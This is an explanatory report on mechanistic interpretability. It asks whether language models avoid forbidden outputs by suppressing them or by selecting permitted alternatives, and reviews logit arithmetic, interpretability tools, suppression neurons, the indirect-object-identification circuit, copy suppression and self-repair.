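# Do language models follow rules by suppressing forbidden options or by selecting permitted ones?

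## What is the difference between suppressing and selecting, and can it be measured?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time and follow many rules in doing so. Some are rules of the language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Others come with the request, such as leaving out a certain word or answering only from a given list. Still others come from safety training, after which a model declines to give instructions for building a weapon, for example. In each case, there is some continuation that the model could have produced but didn't.

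A language model can avoid a forbidden option by suppressing it, by selecting a permitted one, or by doing both. In suppression, parts of the model lower the forbidden option's score or block the information that would lead to that option. In selection, parts of the model raise the scores of one or more permitted options so that the forbidden one is outscored.

To complete the sentence "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a language model might call up animals in general and then suppress frogs and newts. Or it might turn "not an amphibian" into a positive idea, perhaps mammals, and promote that. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) treats these as rival hypotheses, called suppression and construction. Both can produce "mammal", so telling them apart requires looking at the computation inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al.,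 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

### From text to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, as a candidate for the next place in the text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers have studied a great deal, has 50,257 tokens to score. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

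p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

where z_i is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole model again, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs.

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of transformers on this sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for each token, which gives each token a score called a logit. Since the vector is a sum of contributions from many parts of the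 model, so is each logit. We can therefore measure whether any single part raised or lowered the forbidden token's logit, and by how much, although a normalisation step that rescales the vector just before the multiplication makes the contributions slightly harder to separate.

An attention head is a part of the model that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. One set of its weights determines which positions it reads from, and a separate set determines what it writes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), a study of a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, likewise separates what a head attends to from what it does with that information. A head that reads the name "Mary" can write a vector that raises the model's score for "Mary" or one that lowers it, and its reading pattern may look the same in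 both cases.

The other parts are feed-forward neurons. A neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled up when the pattern is stronger. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed how this changes token scores in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If the product of the neuron's vector and a token's matrix row is positive, the neuron raises that token's score when it fires, and if the product is negative, it lowers the score. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 37,000 of these neurons (3,072 in each of 12 layers), and any one of them can raise some tokens' scores while lowering others.

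### Why the output cannot settle it

Suppose that a text has only five possible continuations. A, B and C are permitted, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. F is forbidden and has the highest logit, 3. The last one, G, is a near-synonym of F that whoever wrote the rule forgot to list, and its logit is 2.5. The probabilities then depend as follows on what the model does about F:

| | A | B | C | F (forbidden) | G (unlisted) |
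|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 17.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 28.1% |
| F lowered by 4 | 31.2% | 11.5% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 51.5% |
| A, B, C and G raised by 4 | 31.2% | 11.5% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 51.5% |
| A alone raised by 4 | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| A, B and C raised by 4 | 63.2% | 23.2% | 8.5% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Lowering F by 4 and raising the other four by 4 give exactly the same probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them cancels out in the division. No amount of sampling from the model could therefore tell the two apart, and neither could the probabilities themselves, which are usually the most that a company selling access to a model will report. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that an outsider can recover the logits from log-probabilities only in centred form, with their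 average subtracted. In the example, both pushes look the same after centring, with F down by 3.2 and each of the others up by 0.8.

This case is slightly artificial, since it is hard to see why a model would raise every token except one by an equal amount. A model would more naturally select by raising one or two tokens, and that affects G very differently from lowering F. Lowering F by 4 cuts its odds from about 6 to 7 down to about 1 to 63. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a paper on competing objectives in Llama 2, proves in general that changing one logit by some amount shifts that token's log-odds by the same amount. The lost probability goes to the other options in proportion to what they already had. G had the most, so it becomes the most likely continuation, at just over half. If the point of the rule was the meaning of F, the rule now fails more often than not, even though F itself hardly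 ever appears. Raising A instead brings G down to 2.8%, even though that change doesn't target G.

In practice, models do produce unlisted options. Developers who use OpenAI's models can discourage particular tokens, but the company's help page warns that if "pot" is discouraged, a sentence about what one needs for making soup may end in "saucepan". A discouraged word can also reappear with a capital letter or in smaller pieces. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) reports a less harmless example from models playing Taboo in Italian, a game in which the player describes the word on a card without using the words printed below it. When the forbidden words and their relatives were blocked, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B produced valid descriptions for 98.5% of the cards. Across the models tested, nearly all the failures that remained with blocking were descriptions that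 contained the target word itself, which was not on the list.

None of this makes selection the safer method in general. Selection leans on its favourite. If some further rule excludes A, then F is back at 56% and G at 34%, whereas with F lowered the loss of A would leave F at about 2%. (G would be at 75%, so the unlisted option remains a problem.)

If the push is removed, F returns to 46.3% whether the push had lowered F or raised A. The return of forbidden output therefore shows that some push has gone and that the underlying model still favours F, but it doesn't show whether the push had worked by suppression or selection.

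Researchers often score experiments by the logit difference between two candidate answers, as Zhou and colleagues do, because it translates directly into the ratio of their probabilities, but this score has the same limitation. In the example, F's logit starts 1 above A's. Lowering F by 4 or raising A by 4 puts A 3 ahead, which makes A about twenty times as probable as F. However, G's probability is 51.5% if F is lowered and 2.8% if A is raised. The logit difference is a good measure of whether a rule works on a chosen pair, but researchers need to look at the two logits separately to see which one moved.

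The ambiguity is much smaller inside the model, where we can inspect each part's contribution to every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit still has no effect on the output, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, centre the logits before measuring anything. With five options, centring blurs the distinction between suppression and selection, as above. With 50,257, it has little effect on the distinction, because lowering a single token by 4 moves the average by less than a ten-thousandth. Suppression then appears as one token, or a small group of related tokens, falling relative to the rest, and selection as a few tokens rising. Under this convention, raising every token except F equally would count as suppression, which seems right because it has exactly the same effect on the output as lowering F.

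### Where a rule can act, and what happens without one

In the example, the rule acts on the token's score at the very end of the process, and a rule can work without acting anywhere else. For instance, a setting in OpenAI's programming interface adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit just before sampling. The documentation describes the extremes as a ban and an "exclusive selection", so the same setting can suppress or select a token without changing anything inside the model. Attention heads and neurons inside the model can raise or lower a token's score in much the same way.

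A rule can also act earlier, by changing what attention heads read. Suppose F scores high because a head copies it from the prompt. If the head reads from another position instead, F never gets that score, and no part has to lower it. This still counts as suppression because it blocks the information that leads to F, but a researcher who looked only for parts that directly lower F's score would miss it. A head divides its attention among positions with another softmax, so the equivalence in the output also occurs here, and attention to the forbidden position can drop either because that position's score fell or because another position's score rose.

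The largest unit on which a rule can act is the whole response. A chat model can't refuse a request just by banning one token, because a harmful answer could begin with any of hundreds of words, most of them harmless. A refusal is also a response in its own right, with its own typical opening. The model's computation therefore has to favour one course, such as declining, over another, such as answering. Raising the refusal and blocking the answer are different mechanisms at this level too, and evidence from one level does not carry over to another. For example, a signal that selects declining over answering will also lower the probability of the words that usually open an answer, so someone who measured only those words would report suppression even though the model had selected the refusal.

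Everything so far has assumed a default, which is what the model does when no signal raises or lowers an option. In the example, the default is F, at 46.3%. The default is less obvious for whole responses. A model might answer unless something stops it, or decline unless something permits it to answer (declining can be the default for questions of fact). The default matters when part of the model fails. A model that answers by default will answer a harmful request if the part that detects such requests fails, whereas a model that declines by default will be unhelpful but do no harm if the part that permits answers fails.

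Single heads also have something like a default. When a head isn't contributing anything useful, it tends to put its attention on the first token of the text, which carries hardly any information. Zhou and colleagues found that in six open models, the first token and the current one together received between 64% and 80% of the attention from the last position of their prompts, averaged over all heads. They used this to switch heads off. They restricted a head to those two positions, so that it could bring in nothing from elsewhere, and left the rest of the model running.

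### The measuring tools

Some tools only read a model's internal state, while others change it and record the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues, who built a browser tool that lets beginners do both, describe this as the difference between what a model represents and what it uses.

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though no layers remained. It shows which tokens the intermediate vector favours, but not whether later layers use those tokens or overwrite them. In one example from *PatchLens*, the vector at the word "Tower" (of the Eiffel Tower) ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. If a forbidden token F rises in the ranking and then falls in the last few layers, that looks like suppression. If it never rises, selection is more likely, or a block on what the heads read. The ranking in early layers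 is not very reliable because, as Barez and colleagues point out, intermediate vectors may have quite a different format from the one the final step expects. They also describe a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an intermediate vector would lead the model to output later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

Direct logit attribution applies the scoring step to the output of one part alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a companion to the logit lens, for studying the contribution of a single layer or head. It measures how much a head or neuron directly raised or lowered a token's logit, but not the part's indirect effect through the information it supplied to later parts. Of these tools, it comes closest to measuring suppression and selection, because its result is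 negative when a part lowers a logit and positive when it raises one. However, a part can lower a token's score without any rule being involved. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons free up room in the residual stream by reading what an earlier part wrote and writing its negative.

Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the model and runs the model again. This shows what the model does without that part, but not how much the part was contributing, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. When the head is removed, the logit may drop by only 0.2, because later parts add 0.3 more than they did before. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was erratic, sometimes slight and sometimes larger than the original effect. They expect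 the same compensation, in the opposite direction, for heads that lower a token's logit. Removing one suppressing head may therefore raise the forbidden token's logit far less than the head's direct contribution would suggest, so a weak ablation result is poor evidence that there was no suppression.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Researchers may substitute zeros, the part's average output, or its output on unrelated text, and these choices can give different results. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, substituting zeros could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been helping it, only because the final normalisation changed. The default is what the model does without any push, so an estimate of it depends partly on this arbitrary choice of replacement.

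Suppression is fairly easy to recognise when ablation and attribution agree. Attribution shows that the part lowers F's logit substantially and an average token's logit only a little. Ablating the part raises F's logit and leaves the logits of A, B and C roughly unchanged. If the part works by selection, ablating it lowers the logits of the permitted tokens and hardly changes F's logit, although F's probability rises. Because F's probability rises in both cases, we need to look at logits as well as probabilities to tell them apart.

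Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". If inserting a single vector from the Paris run into the Rome run makes the model produce "Paris", that vector carried enough information to change the answer. Patching shows that a state is sufficient for a behaviour in that setting, but it cannot show how the model computed the state or rule out that the same information was also present elsewhere. To locate where a prohibition takes effect, researchers can run a prompt with the rule and a nearly identical one without it, then swap states between the runs until F returns.

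A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from the model's internal vectors. It can show that the vectors contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. This makes probe results especially hard to interpret in the study of forbidden words. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that prohibited concepts often remain recoverable from the internal state even when the model's text avoids them. That could mean that the concept is still pushing the model toward the forbidden text. It could equally mean, as the paper suggests, that a model has to represent a concept to avoid it.

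Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal vector into features, which are directions that each represent a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at a time. Zhou and colleagues note that this can reduce the units to study in a layer from more than 10,000 neurons to fewer than 100 active features. However, finding a concept in a vector this way does not show that the model itself uses that feature in its computation. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including features that split in two or change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

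Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the residual stream during a run. It shows that the direction can influence a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it to produce that behaviour. A feature can also represent a word clearly and still have little influence on whether the word appears. In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues found the feature most active on each forbidden word and steered Gemma away from it. The share of valid descriptions rose from 34.0% with no constraint to 55.7%, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed the words to avoid.

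Successful steering also needs careful interpretation. Adding or removing a single direction can make many chat models refuse or comply, but Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may be only one of several structures, across several layers, that affect whether the model refuses. An experimenter who subtracts it has found one effective place to intervene, but the model may normally control refusal elsewhere.

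## Do a model's parts mostly push words up or push them down?

Even when a model continues ordinary text, where no rule forbids any word, its attention heads and neurons raise some tokens' scores and lower others. We need to know how much they lower scores in such text before we can treat a lowered score as a sign of rule-following. If neurons routinely lower the scores of all sorts of words, finding one that lowers a forbidden word's score is weak evidence that the model is following a rule.

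In 2022, Geva and colleagues framed the question as promotion versus elimination. A token could rank first because neurons raise its score, lower its rivals' scores, or do both.

### The evidence for promotion

Their test relies on the fact that the output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

Here x is the residual stream, k_i is neuron i's pattern, and v_i is its fixed vector, which the paper calls a value vector. The function f turns negative inputs into zero, or nearly so, and m_i is how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron adds m_i (e_w · v_i) to the score of a token w, where e_w is the token's matrix row. Since e_w · v_i is the same for every text, each neuron has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and only m_i depends on the text.

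Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text through two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model called WikiLM. In each layer, they kept the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured as how strongly the neuron fired times the length of its value vector. They then looked at saturation events, in which a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays, and elimination events, in which the leading token loses first place. For elimination events, they used the layer in each example where the leading token fell furthest in the ranking. For example, "cow" is eliminated if it leads and then drops to fifth behind "dog", "cat", "goat" and "horse".

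For each event they recorded the highest, mean and lowest of the ten contributions to the token in question, and averaged these over all events:

| | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token taking the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token losing the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token taking the lead for good | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token losing the lead | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

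Ten randomly chosen neurons contributed almost nothing in either direction. In GPT-2, the ten largest contributions together added about 13 points to the score of the token that took the lead and about 1 point to the score of the token it overtook. The old leader's score therefore stays mostly the same while another token's rises past it. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers work by promotion, which this report calls selection.

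The GPT-2 figures support that conclusion fairly well, but they don't show that downward pushes are rare. Winning tokens received a stronger downward push (−4.9) than losing ones (−3.6), but they won because the upward pushes were larger still. In WikiLM the mean is close to zero for both winners and losers, so the case for promotion there depends on the single highest contribution. The scores are also raw products that haven't been centred, so a neuron that raised every token equally would count as promoting the winner.

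The test covered only ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, about a quarter of one percent, and many small downward pushes from the others could add up to a large one. It also left out attention heads, and both models were small even for 2022. The saturation events came only from layers before the last one, which matters because Geva and colleagues found strong downward pushes on the leading token in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM. They traced the extreme scores to under 2% of the value vectors, including a group in the upper layers that pushes up rare, unlikely words, and they suggested that this group leaves the order of the top candidates unchanged.

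### Neurons that lower the word just read

To find out what single neurons do, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for themes in the 30 tokens that a neuron's value vector raises most. One GPT-2 neuron, for instance, raises "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Such a list leaves out the tokens that the neuron lowers.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, also looked at the tokens that neurons push down. They studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters and identified neurons in the first half of each network that detect particular tokens. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens (five at most) was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. One fires on "weather" and its variants, raises "patterns"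 and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers "weather" itself. Another fires on "school", raises "district" and lowers "school".

Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons point away from the tokens they detect. This pushes those tokens down, but it has nothing to do with prohibition. The residual stream at the word "weather" starts as a representation of "weather" and has to become a prediction of the next word, so the old content has to be cleared out at some point. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in 2021. Voita and colleagues showed that a large class of neurons in OPT explicitly removes the current word, rather than leaving it to be buried under later additions.

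### Suppression at the end of the network

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by their permanent rankings of the vocabulary. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the scoring matrix and looked at the shape of the resulting distribution:

- A prediction neuron raises a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others roughly alone. Its distribution has heavy tails (high kurtosis) and leans to the positive side.
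- A suppression neuron lowers such a set, for example the tokens that contain an opening bracket. Its distribution also has heavy tails but leans to the negative side.
- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One such neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. Its effects have a high variance overall.

Partition neurons can't be classified as either suppressing or selecting tokens, because adding 1 to the logits of half the tokens and subtracting 1 from the rest gives the same probabilities as adding 2 to the first half alone.

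In five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. This pattern might have been an artifact of GPT-2's using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the count on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. They proposed amending the 2022 conclusion to say that late feed-forward layers build predictions through both promotion and suppression.

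Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from three families. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers and then declined, while suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, at least three times the density in Pythia or GPT-2.

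Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a set of tokens such as years, fire far more often when the next token is in that set. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activity of a single neuron, whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and classifiers using them did about as well as the model itself. A firing suppression neuron is therefore often a sign that the tokens it suppresses are likely.

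Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that each neuron gives a slightly unreliable estimate of whether a year comes next, and that adding up many of them, some raising years and some lowering them, gives a more reliable one. On this account, suppression neurons adjust the model's confidence. Lad and colleagues found that these neurons can make a prediction more certain by lowering the next most likely words, or less certain by lowering the most likely one. In some Pythia models, predictions did become less certain in the last layers. Both studies identified the neurons from their weights, but neither removed the suppression neurons as a group to see what the model would do without them, so their purpose is still partly a guess.

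### How the findings fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tokens at different depths. The promotion test tracked the leading candidate for the next word. The neurons in OPT push down the word just read, which is seldom that candidate, so their effect would barely have shown up in the test. The suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia are concentrated at the very end of the model, where the 2022 scores also turned strongly negative. The analysis of saturation events partly excluded this region.

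The studies also use different measures. Geva and colleagues measured how strongly neurons fired on real text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues and Lad and colleagues counted neurons whether or not they fired. A layer with more suppression neurons than prediction neurons can still push words up more than down if the suppression neurons fire rarely or weakly. None of these studies adds up all the pushes in a model, so "mostly up" fairly describes only how a token becomes the top prediction in the layers before the last few.

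### Newer models

Unlike GPT-2 and OPT, which are older designs, many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two values from the residual stream, passes the first through a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs, and multiplies the result by the second. If the second value is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The same neuron can therefore raise a word in one sentence and lower it in the next, so you can't tell from its output weights alone whether it is a prediction or a suppression neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B. If the word "when" is not yet among the candidates, the neuron raises it if the context suggests a time expression and lowers it further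 if not.

They sorted the neurons of 12 such models by comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes. An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, write along a direction they also read. More than 80% of these are of an enriching type. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers, and all 12 models show the same shift from enriching to depleting.

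Old and new designs thus both seem to tend towards removal at the end of the network, but the early removal may not occur in newer ones. In GPT-2 most depletion neurons are in the earlier layers, as are the token detectors in OPT, and Gerstner and Schütze question how far those older findings generalise. Their own evidence comes from weights and a handful of hand-picked neurons, without any ablation. Removing a direction is also not quite the same as lowering a token's score.

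In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before answering. The proportions at each depth were much like those in ordinary models. In most of the looped models, these neurons are mainly in the closing layers, which run only once. Ouro has no separate closing layers, so they are inside the repeated block. On each new pass, Ouro's early layers then have to turn a nearly finished prediction back into a more general representation. Suppression neurons seem to appear wherever the network produces its final answer.

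### When late layers override a right answer

Late adjustments do not always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers about evenly. Yet a linear probe at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including cases where the model then answered wrongly.

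Using the logit lens, they tracked the gap between the probability of the answer given and that of the correct one. In Qwen, the final layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, its feed-forward part by 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward part by 4. In Llama, the final layer's feed-forward part produced nearly all the widening (about 7.5 points). Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

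Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer, but the gap grows just as much if the model raises "1" as if it lowers "3". Since Qwen outputs "1" almost regardless of the word, selection of a default answer is at least as plausible. They also measured the gap only on wrongly answered prompts, where the wrong answer must end up ahead. Activation patching on a separate set of prompts gives some independent support. Inserting the output of one head in Qwen's final layer from a run that favoured the correct answer made the result 10 to 15% worse. That score is also a difference between logits, so it doesn't show which logit moved. Either way, late layers pushed these models away from information they already had, even though no rule required it.

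A late drop can also be misleading. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a suppression effect that was expected to be found in the feed-forward parts of layers 28 to 35. When those parts were patched one at a time, none had an effect of the right size.

In other cases, late suppression does serve a rule, though an unstated one. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, which a model has to list without repeating itself. At each step, the middle and later layers raise all the answers, including those already given. Attention heads and feed-forward layers then lower the answers already used, and the final layers raise the remaining ones again. Feed-forward layers can't look back at earlier text, so they probably depend on attention heads to signal which answers are already there. Some heads lower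 a repeated name directly. According to *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), this ability develops later in training than copying does.

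## How does a model avoid naming the wrong person?

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". "John" is a plausible wrong answer because that name appears twice in the sentence. Nothing in the prompt forbids it, so the model has to work out from the sentence which name to avoid. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is one of the most studied behaviours in mechanistic interpretability.

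Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name led by 3.56 logits on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

### How the circuit arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, working backwards from the output. To test whether a head affects some later part, they replaced what the head sends to that part with what it would have sent in a sentence with three unrelated names. They left the head's other connections alone and recorded how far the logit difference fell. The main steps they found are these:

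1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word just after it. They write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring that signal to the final position.
3. Three name-mover heads, in later layers, attend to a name and raise its score. With the signal in place, they attend mostly to "Mary".

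A head determines where to read by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this input, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition therefore acts mainly on what the name movers read, not on the logit of "John". These two effects are easy to confuse. For example, in a summary of the circuit printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote that the S-inhibition heads identify the subject's name and "actively suppress its logit at the final position".

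The name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers will also copy "John" if the S-inhibition signal directs them to it. When the researchers substituted S-inhibition output from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 in favor of "Mary" to 3.16 in favor of "John".

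By combining outputs from different altered sentences, they also separated two parts of the signal, the repeated name itself and its position. The logit difference was roughly

2.31 × P + 0.99 × N

where P is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is the other name's position. N is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name.

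The circuit uses suppression followed by selection. It blocks the information that would lead to "John" and then raises "Mary". The shift in attention doesn't show whether the signal lowered the attention score of "John" or raised that of "Mary", but lowering seems the more natural reading because the signal consists of information about "John".

The circuit avoids a repeated name, which is not quite the same as avoiding the person who gives the drink. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur twice. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

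The explanation is incomplete. The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by up to 3.09 logits. They also did not analyse the feed-forward layers, which the model needs to do the task.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Two heads near the end of GPT-2 Small attend to "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

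McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that its main function is to lower the logit of any word, not just a name, that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. It does this by attending to the word's earlier occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about the drink, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the text, so the head lowers its logit too, but not by enough to change the model's first choice.

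The head's weights fit this description well. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, a prediction of that token at the current position makes the head attend most strongly to an earlier copy of it. Both figures come from idealised inputs, but in real text, when the head attended substantially to a word, that word was among the ten it lowered most in 78% of cases.

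To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped out everything else. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of it that lowered those same words. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

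D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure depends a good deal on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45% when the measure is the size of the change at each word, regardless of direction. Parts of the same procedure also gave more than 50% for many heads that are not negative heads, so 76.9% is not as far above the baseline as it looks. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention only from the words the model was predicting. This recovered 25% of the head's effect at first, and 61% after they added related words and a fitted adjustment for each token. Copy suppression is therefore a good description of what head 10.7 does when it is active, but it describes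 less well when the head becomes active.

The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to, which a ban on a single token does not. The attended word was often among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but not the most lowered. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a variant of the word, such as "prison" for "prisons". Suppression inside a model can therefore cover some of the capitalized forms, plurals and word fragments that a ban on one token misses. These are still forms of the same word, which are much easier to cover than synonyms.

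Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", even though no rule in the task forbids that name. So, as with suppression neurons, a lowered logit alone is weak evidence of a prohibition, and the same caution applies to heads that attend to a word the prompt prohibits. On ordinary text, copy suppression seems to make the model better calibrated. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it.

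McDougall and colleagues found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia models. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that some heads in the much larger Gemma 3 12B help lower the original answer's score once the prompt negates it.

### What happens without the name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than they expected. Later heads made up for almost the whole loss. This was an early observation of self-repair, which has at least two quite different causes.

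Some of the later heads are backups that can also copy names. They attend to names less while the name movers are active. Without the name movers, they attend to names more and copy them. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads also start copying if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. Both groups thus seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers' output normally limits the backups' copying.

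When the name movers are removed, the negative heads compensate by suppressing less, not by taking over the copying. Suppose that the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and that a negative head subtracts 2 in response. Removing the name movers loses the 3, but the negative head then stops subtracting 2, so the logit falls by only 1. A researcher who looked only at this drop would conclude that the name movers contribute a third of what they do. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads, and nearly all of that came from copy suppression switching off.

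With the name movers removed, head 10.7's contribution to the logit difference became positive. The head could have begun to promote "Mary", but lowering "John" more than "Mary" would have the same effect on the difference. Copy suppression would predict the larger drop for "John" if the model without its name movers leaned more towards "John" at that point.

Self-repair does not require dropout, although Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a model so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token. Some feed-forward layers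 also lowered the top token's logit, and lowered it less once the attention layer was no longer raising it. This is the same pattern as in the negative heads, but in feed-forward layers and on questions of fact.

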